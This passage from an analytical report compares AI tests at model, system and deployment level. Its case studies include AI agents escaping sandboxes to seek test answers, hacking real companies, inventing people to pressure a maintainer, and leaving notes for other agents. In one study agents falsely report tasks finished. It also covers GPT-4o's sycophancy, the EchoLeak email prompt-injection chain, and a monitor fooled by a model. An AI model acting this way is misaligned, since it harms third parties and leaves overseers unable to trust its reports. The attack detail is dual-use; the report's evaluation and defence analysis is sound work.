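| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models, yet it gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. On Llama the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), so those two comparisons hardly test whether more attacks help. On Qwen, PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in one comparison and the stronger in the other, and only one of the gaps was large. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen model. The results do show that a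 much larger collection need not give a better defence.

The likely reason is that the attack programs repeat themselves. A program that finds one trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, earns its reward by using the same trick on every task. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its program satisfied them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

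To compare strategies rather than wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies. They then had a model rate, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks the programs had never seen. If a program keeps finding new strategies, its rating should rise as its collection grows. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising early in training. He and colleagues' own program, which earns an extra reward for successful attacks that the list cannot explain, reached about 0.6. Some advantage was to be expected, because its training rewards much the same thing that the rating measures.

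Anyone who reads that thousands of attacks on a product failed or succeeded should therefore ask how many different strategies those attacks involved. A developer who retrains an agent on 7,000 versions of one trick may fix only one vulnerability.

### The same applications under three kinds of test

Neither Microsoft's account nor the contest compares different ways of testing one product. NIST did so in a pilot of its ARIA programme, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, required every application to go through three kinds of test, each with its own questions:

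- **Model testing** used a few scripted prompts to check whether the application and its safeguards did what the developer claimed.
- **Red teaming** asked how many violations people could produce on purpose, and under what conditions the safeguards failed.
- **Field testing** asked what people come across in regular use, what they make of it, and what they intend to do next.

NIST's "model testing" sent scripted prompts to the same finished application that the other testers used, so all three kinds of test targeted a system rather than a bare model. Field testing added one part of a deployment, which was people with goals of their own.

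The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. A TV guide had to discuss a series up to a certain episode without revealing later events, which represented protecting dangerous information, such as information about biological materials. A meal planner had to respect diets and allergies, as a proxy for AI that serves some groups badly. A travel planner called Pathfinder had to avoid stating falsehoods confidently. An application could also fail by being too cautious, since withholding permitted information counted as a violation.

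The script for the meal planner began with a request for a Fourth of July menu of hamburgers and hot dogs, then changed the guest to a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to get recipes that contained forbidden ingredients. Field testers planned a meal to suit their own diets or preferences, chatting until they felt they had what they needed, and then filled in a questionnaire.

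Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the pilot's final report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The public red-teaming event was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). Far fewer people contributed to the published scores. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analysed three of the applications using questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, along with experts' annotations of 196 conversations.

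The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher means riskier. They measure whether an application is valid and reliable, which includes being helpful, being up to date and keeping to its guardrails. The first three columns of figures in the table are the scores NIST (2025) published. The last two average only the five questions the expert annotators answered in all three kinds of test. For the scripted prompts, those five questions make up the whole score.

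| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Red teaming, shared questions | Field testing, shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

Each application got its worst published score from a different kind of test: the travel planner from red teaming, the TV guide from field testing and the meal planner from the scripted prompts. A company that had run only the scripted prompts would have thought its travel planner almost faultless.

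Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. NIST took the median of the field testers' five answers but averaged the red teamers' answers. The TV guide's median was 5.00, whereas averaging would have given it a field score of about 3.46, just below its score for red teaming. Field testers rated the guide 5.00 on each of three questions, about whether it was unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but 0.0 on whether it had revealed any spoilers. So they complained mainly that the product was poor, and hardly at all that it revealed spoilers. Perhaps it avoided spoilers by withholding information that users were entitled to, which someone who wants to use a TV guide has more reason to mind than someone trying to break it.

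On the shared questions, red teaming gave risk scores 0.6 to 0.9 points higher than field testing for all three applications. This is to be expected because the red teamers were trying to cause failures. The scripted prompts gave the lowest score for two applications but by far the highest for the meal planner.

Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The script had only eight prompts, one of which asked for the meat "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues also note that the high scores come from small samples.

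The answers to some questions seem to reflect the annotators more than the applications. For superfluous information, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing, but a travel planner, a TV guide and a meal planner from different developers are unlikely to be equally wordy. Violations were also hard to judge, even with a subject as simple as television. In 111 of 964 risk annotations, the annotators could not determine whether the application had broken its rules.

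The published scores have no margin of error, and NIST warns that comparing the applications is not meaningful because each had a different task. The same caution applies to small differences between the kinds of test. The field testers used the applications in a test environment, not as customers, and only their questionnaire answers indicate what they would do with a recipe or an itinerary.

The stand-ins also limit the results. AI companies train their models heavily to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and presumably very little to withhold the ending of *Friends*. An application that leaks plot twists may still protect information about biological weapons, and the reverse is also possible.

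Field testing has an advantage that doesn't depend on these scores. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that when thousands of people make up their own test questions, a developer can hardly train a model on them in advance. The pilot had 19 field testers, too few to benefit much from this.

In October 2024, some of the highest-scoring red teamers from the pilot met at a security conference in Virginia for a follow-up that tested systems closer to commercial products. They attacked office software that used generative AI, including a text-to-video tool and an application that answers questions about documents. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that they found 139 new ways to break the systems. The full results remained unpublished, reportedly for political reasons, so outsiders could not check how many of the 139 were distinct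 or how serious they were.

### Agents with live email and chat accounts

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. Unlike ARIA's applications, which could only talk, these agents could take actions, and the setting was much closer to a real deployment.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to messaging services, tools, a long-term memory and a schedule. Each had its own cloud machine, an email account and access to a Discord chat server, where it communicated with its owner, other people and in some cases other agents. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any command on their machines, some with administrator rights, and could rewrite the files containing their own instructions.

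The researchers describe eleven failures. In one, an agent in a conflict over keeping information confidential had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed that they had not. A red team that read only the agents' messages would have recorded those tasks as done.

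Many of the failures required more than one person or agent. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and an attacker could pose as the owner. Unsafe practices and defamatory claims spread from agent to agent. Testing a chatbot with a single user could not reveal these problems, because there is no owner to impersonate and no second agent to mislead. Other failures, such as loops that used up computing resources, came from agents running continuously.

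Some attacks failed. The agents refused to help with email spoofing, rejected a social engineering attempt and recognised a malicious message that the attacker had broadcast to all of them. In one case they warned each other about a suspicious request. Shapira and colleagues selected both the agents' failures and the failed attacks as examples, so the study gives no success rate. They argue that the method suits the search for unforeseen problems, for which one concrete case is often enough.

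A company might see fewer such failures, since the researchers put no restrictions on the use of tools. However, the agents were less autonomous than the set-up suggests. Their scheduled tasks often failed to start and people prompted most of their actions, so the study provides little evidence about agents that work alone for days. The researchers also upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, in the middle of the study, so earlier and later attacks faced different software. The Kimi and Claude agents were on separate servers, and nobody tried the same attacks on the bare models, so the study cannot show which failures came from the model, although those that depended on a false identity or a second agent clearly needed the setting. The researchers still found these failures in a planned laboratory test, unlike failures that come to light without testing once a product is in use.

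### From model scores to laboratory work

A deployment also includes what people manage to do with an AI's answers, which tests of dangerous knowledge usually don't measure. In biology, leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but these tests don't measure manual skill, or whether a novice knows what to ask and can follow the replies over weeks of work. Many people have nonetheless inferred from the results that a novice with such a model could do dangerous work.

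Hong and colleagues tested the inference in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised controlled trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned some participants to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Together, the tasks represented the stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent assessors judged the results.

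AI help made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. The completion rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, or four or five people in each group. With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the rate.

The results for individual tasks are more compatible with AI having an effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI doing anything from reducing a novice's chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

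The trial shows that a model's danger cannot be inferred directly from its test score. If a model's ability to beat experts on written tests were enough to make novices competent in the laboratory, far more than one in twenty would have finished. For novices using these models, a refusal probably prevented less harm than the written tests suggested. The trial did not include trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from the same answers.

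The participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. A model that better explains failed experiments, or detects when a novice has asked the wrong question, might close some of the gap between results on the written test and in the laboratory. Testing this would require another trial with current models.

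## Failures found after release or outside the test

Some failures reach the public, or a third party's server, before any tester finds them. Like case reports in medicine, these incidents can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is. The important facts about each incident below are which tests the organisation had run, which component failed, and the lowest level (model, system or deployment) at which a test could have revealed the problem.

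### An email that Copilot read

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, documents and chats. In 2025 the security research group Aim Labs showed that an outsider could make it leak that material by sending an email. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses the attack. The attacker has no account at the company and cannot query Copilot. The attack only requires a victim who has Copilot enabled and uses it occasionally.

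1. The attacker's email, with instructions hidden in it, arrives in the employee's mailbox.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts internal data into its answer, as part of a reference to an outside address.
4. The employee's software contacts that address while displaying the answer, and the data go out with the request.

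Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link.

Microsoft had foreseen the danger. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed or redacted certain output, such as external links, and browser rules kept Copilot's pages from loading anything from unapproved domains. The attack got past all three defences. Each might have done well when tested alone, so Microsoft needed to test the whole chain. In such a test, a tester sends an email from an outside account, asks Copilot an ordinary question, and checks whether a planted secret leaves the network.

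A test therefore had to cover at least the system to reveal the leak. Microsoft could have tried the attack on its own copy of the product, without using a real customer's deployment. *EchoLeak* calls the underlying fault a "scope violation", in which text from an outsider leads the model to use data that the outsider has no right to see. David C passes on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Following that rule would have broken the chain at the third step.

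Because researchers found the flaw, EchoLeak is evidence of what an attacker could have taken. It is not evidence that anyone took it.

### An update that tested well with users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the update had made the model too sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

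OpenAI's offline evaluations of the ChatGPT update, which run a model on prepared prompts before release, gave good results. So did its A/B tests, which compare how users of the new and old versions respond. Some expert testers said the model seemed "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway. Techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* quotes the company's later view that the offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy and that the A/B tests lacked the right signals.

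OpenAI's first explanation, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. The company trains its models on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, which people tend to give to answers that agree with them. If the A/B tests that were supposed to detect this fault also counted immediate approval, a flattering model would do well in them for the same reason it did well in training.

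This case suggests that testing at a higher level is not always better. The A/B tests ran in a live deployment with real users but missed a fault in the model's weights. The lowest revealing level was the model, because a tester with a chat window could have found the fault by describing a reckless plan and seeing whether the model praised it. The tester could also have posed as two users with opposite views and asked for the model's opinion each time, much as the sycophancy questions in Gringras's experiment do.

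The full seriousness of the sycophancy would have been harder to see in a test of the model alone. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can amplify sycophancy, and memory is part of the system, not the model. Whether a lonely or angry person comes to rely on the flattery over several weeks depends on the deployment.

### Grok's old instructions and its image editor

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought back a set of old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours.

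Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes some of the instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to ignore its core values in certain circumstances.

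If that account is right, a model that had passed every test in June would have passed them again on 8 July, because the weights had not changed. To find the failure, a red team would have had to test at least the system with the new code in place. Even then, it could have missed the failure if it sent only polite posts, because an AI instructed to match the tone of a post will answer a polite one politely.

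Other accounts add further causes. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which points to a weakness in the model. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. She thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too.

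These explanations can all be true. A prompt can only bring out behaviour that the weights allow, and a different model might have declined to follow the same instructions. To separate the causes, xAI could run the same posts through the same model with and without the old instructions, then give those instructions to other models. Its published explanation identifies the change made just before the posts, which may well have triggered them, but does not measure how much the model was at fault.

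Around the turn of 2026, users of X asked Grok's image editor to sexualise photographs of real people, and Grok posted the results in the same public threads. A test of the image model could have revealed that it would make such pictures, and a developer can have a model refuse all such edits.

The scale of the harm came from the setting. X put the photographs, the editor and the audience in one place, so a user could target a stranger with a single reply, and the stranger's followers might see the edited picture before she did. In a separate app, the user would have had to save the photograph, upload it and post the result. Only a test that considered how people behave on X could have predicted that difference.

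### Hacking tests that reached real companies

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* adds Meta to the list. In the three disclosed cases, the testers had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by breaking through a barrier, Anthropic's found a connection that someone had left open by mistake, and AISI's had permission to use it.

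OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal service. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke into its production servers to look for them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

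A later OpenAI technical report traces the behaviour to May. An agent in training needed files from the internet, which it could not reach, so it tried to break through the package service. Other agents began to leave notes for one another in the service, such as a request for a missing file, and the notes grew into a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to ExploitGym. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the service out. OpenAI removed the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

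Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents also tend to work longer on tasks they cannot solve, which gives them more time to explore. The figure therefore does not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time. OpenAI found that both difficulty and time were associated with joining the board.

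The model was also part of the cause. In training, agents had sometimes earned rewards by copying a hidden answer or getting around a restriction, and OpenAI found that this behaviour became more frequent as training went on. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt can reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. The word "can" suggests that this is the most favourable comparison. A hundredfold fall from, say, 50% would still leave attacks in one run in 200, which is a lot for a test that a company runs thousands of times.

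OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests.

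In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In the second, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, including a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials it collected there to gain further access. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed anything.

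Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. Anthropic revised this judgment in September, after its researchers restarted the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 mostly continued when the signs that the target was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased and its conduct as reckless, and writes that Anthropic should not have relied on what Claude said it believed.

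**AISI.** The third disclosure concerned a single hacking challenge, which AISI had run 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. One agent also left instructions and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

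AISI stresses that no model escaped. It had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and it had not told them to leave real people alone because it did not think a safety-trained model would need that instruction. In some runs a faulty prompt made it seem that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct prompts. AISI noticed the misbehaviour only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. It found no resulting harm to anyone outside.

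### Could an earlier test have caught the behaviour?

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

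AISI's researchers also reconstructed their incident in simulation. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

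As the researchers added more information, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

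This resembles cases where a model may refuse a request in chat but carry it out when given tools, except that here the model is an agent both times and only the question differs. A red team that asked Mythos 5 about the ethics of its plan would have found its answers reassuring. Only a test at the system level or above, with tools and a long task, could have revealed the behaviour, although the tools could be simulated.

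Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour is. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The low rates for newer Anthropic models may mean that Anthropic has fixed much of the problem, but they may also mean that the models recognise the test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), while the newer models did so far more often. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to count attacks in such runs as evidence of a fault, since some models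 also say they are in a simulation when they are not.

### A test with real connections is a deployment

In all three cases the evaluators thought they were measuring a model or a system. But each test had what distinguishes a deployment: permissions that staff had chosen, monitoring that might or might not catch a problem, and real people and data within reach. The maintainer who received the malicious code was part of AISI's deployment, though nobody had asked him. (The researchers behind *Agents of Chaos* also gave agents live accounts, but there the people involved knew about the experiment.)

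These accidental deployments also had less protection than the products the public uses. Anthropic calculates that Fable 5's hacking filters would have blocked the company's three main incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that it had overlooked evaluations in its monitoring work, especially those that other organisations run.

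Adding a monitor does not always add an independent safeguard. Anthropic replayed the incidents to a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It caught every incident except the one with Mythos 5, where the monitor too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

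Cutting every connection would be the safest policy, but it has a cost. An agent that cannot download the tools an attacker would use may look less capable than it is, which is the error that good elicitation is supposed to prevent. AISI used to give its hacking tests open internet access as standard, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and has since stopped. It now requires a justification for any access. Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models without hacking filters to do the following:

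- keep the test off the internet by default, and check before each evaluation that it is;
- have the model try to break out first, under close supervision, and fix what it finds;
- confirm that the task has a permitted solution;
- state what is in and out of scope as an instruction;
- monitor the run live, and end it if the agent leaves the scope.

The fourth rule comes directly from the incidents. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" and this turns out to be false, it may conclude that the websites it can reach are simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the barrier fails.

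The second rule means red teaming the test environment before the model. This might have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests, although simply trying to load a web page from the test machine would have exposed it too. OpenAI's barrier was a harder case because it failed through previously unknown flaws. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. But a barrier can still fail, and the outcome then depends on what the model does.

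### Reading incidents as evidence

The table gives the component at fault in each incident and the lowest level at which a test could have revealed it.

| Incident | Component at fault | Lowest revealing level |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Copilot, 2025 | Retrieval that mixed outside email with internal data, and a channel out | System |
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | The model, after training that overweighted short-term feedback | Model |
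| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Old instructions added by code outside the model, according to xAI | System |
| Grok's image editing, turn of 2026 | An editor that accepted such requests, placed in public threads | Model for the pictures, deployment for the scale |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | The agents' willingness to cheat, and a barrier with unknown flaws | System for the behaviour, deployment for the barrier and the shared message board |
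| Anthropic's hacking tests, disclosed from July 2026 | A connection left open, and biased, reckless behaviour | Deployment for the connection, system for the behaviour |
| AISI's hacking test, July 2026 | The model's behaviour, with open access and little live monitoring | System |

The table leaves out every failure that a model test caught in time, so the fact that most rows name the system or the deployment doesn't mean that testing models matters less. If a developer finds in a chat window that its model explains how to make a nerve agent, it retrains the model and no incident follows. Incidents are the failures that earlier tests missed, so they will tend to come from the levels that developers test least, even if model tests catch most problems.

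Rates are even less reliable, because it is unclear which runs belong in the denominator. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) of one hard challenge with internet access. Anthropic initially found them in 6 of 141,006 runs (one in 23,500) across a large mixture of tests, most of which presumably gave the agent no reason or opportunity to take such actions. In August Anthropic found a seventh affected run, then widened its search to about 481 million records of all kinds and found no other case as serious. Using those records as the denominator lowers its rate to one in 69 million, although its models had become no safer.

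The runs are not independent either. Four of Anthropic's seven hit the same company, and some of AISI's agents used what earlier ones had left behind. Within AISI's test, the counts were 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the models is probably real, and the later simulations are consistent with it, but neither count can be used to predict how often a customer's agent would attack an unrelated third party.

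Which incidents become known depends on which organisations search for them and publish what they find. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and its first search, which used an AI agent, missed a fourth incident from January. METR (2026) wrote in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no agents hacking outsiders. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's first search shows that an initial scan can miss incidents. An organisation that searches and publishes also looks more dangerous than competitors that have never searched or don't disclose what they find. People can also disagree about whether something counts as an incident, as they did when the US government forced the suspension of Fable 5.

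Incident databases inherit these problems and add others. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places the events between April and July and counts three organisations. The entry is dated 1 September, eight days before Anthropic disclosed the incident from January. The summary also mentions a temporary halt in AI training, although Anthropic had paused only the higher-risk part. Monthly incident counts based on such entries would partly reflect when companies publish.

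Nearly all the details come from the organisations responsible, which also choose what to release. Outside checks have been short. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of a report by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They focused mainly on 7 to 13 July, so their work checks OpenAI's account of the attack better than its account of the warnings in May and June.

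Hindsight makes those warnings look clearer than they were. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested that models could carry out such an attack. That is fair about ability, but a benchmark in which a model is told to hack gives little idea of whether it will hack a bystander to cheat. The alert of 27 June and the remark that GPT-4o felt "slightly off" both seem decisive now because of what came next. To learn how well such remarks predict failures, OpenAI would have to count the releases about which testers said something similar and nothing went wrong.

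## What laws and standards require to be tested

The organisations behind these incidents mostly decided for themselves what to test. Lawmakers have begun to make some of these decisions, and any law that requires testing must specify what is to be tested and who is responsible. The European Union's AI Act sets separate rules for models and systems, and often assigns the duties to different companies. Two US state laws cover only the most powerful models. Voluntary guides from NIST and from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, cover targets ranging from the model to the people who use it.

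### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The company that puts a model or system on the market is its "provider", and an organisation that uses a system in its work is a "deployer".

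The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only from providers of the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, gives the wording as "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The testing is meant to identify and mitigate systemic risks, which are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

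High-risk systems have separate rules. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or deciding which emergency patients to treat first (Annex III of the Act), or because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do (Annex I). Article 9 requires the provider to consider foreseeable misuse and to test the system before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit its intended purpose.

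The European Commission's *Article 15* requires such a system to be accurate, robust and secure. It lists attacks a provider should guard against, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. This wording describes indirect prompt injection well but fits a jailbreak by the system's own user less well. Article 9's reference to misuse should cover that case.

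Neither article mentions red teaming, but a provider could hardly show that a system resists attack without attacking it. How hard the provider must try is unclear. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and has the Commission encourage others to develop benchmarks (Future of Life Institute, *Article 15*), so the law itself doesn't set the level a system must reach.

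### Which duties already apply

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce it, for example by demanding access to a model, began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. As of the end of 2026, the Act requires providers to attack their most capable models but does not yet require the corresponding tests of high-risk systems. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply.

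A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation's explanation of this exemption does not mention replacing the underlying model, but a replacement should count as a significant change because it can completely change the system's behaviour, even if the screens and functions stay the same.

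The same regulation added a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers systems of every risk class. A provider may not market a system whose purpose is to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. To find out whether its image editor breaks this rule, a provider has to try to produce such images, including by getting around its own filters.

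As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, a model cannot detect whether the person shown has consented. The European Union expects providers of systems intended to make sexual images of real people to include a way of collecting and proving consent. A red team would have to test that step in the system or its deployment. The regulation also bans systems that make sexual images of children, but its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) accept legitimate red teaming for such images where national law provides a defence. A tester's legal position may therefore vary between countries.

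### How the Code of Practice widens a model test

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the detail that Article 55 leaves out about how to test a model. CSET described the code's safety and security chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 55.

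The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text. One recital limits the chapter to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", but adds that developers should consider the system architecture and other software around the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The Code's glossary also counts versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of the same model. Much of what the Code calls a model is therefore a system in this report's sense.

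Three of the Code's requirements bring systems into the tests:

- **Elicitation.** Developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors". If attackers would fine-tune the model or build a scaffold for it, the testers must be able to do this too.
- **Expected use.** Tests must "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)". A developer that plans to sell a coding agent cannot rely on a chat test.
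- **Safeguards.** Developers must test their safeguards under attack, as thoroughly as their case for releasing the model depends on them.

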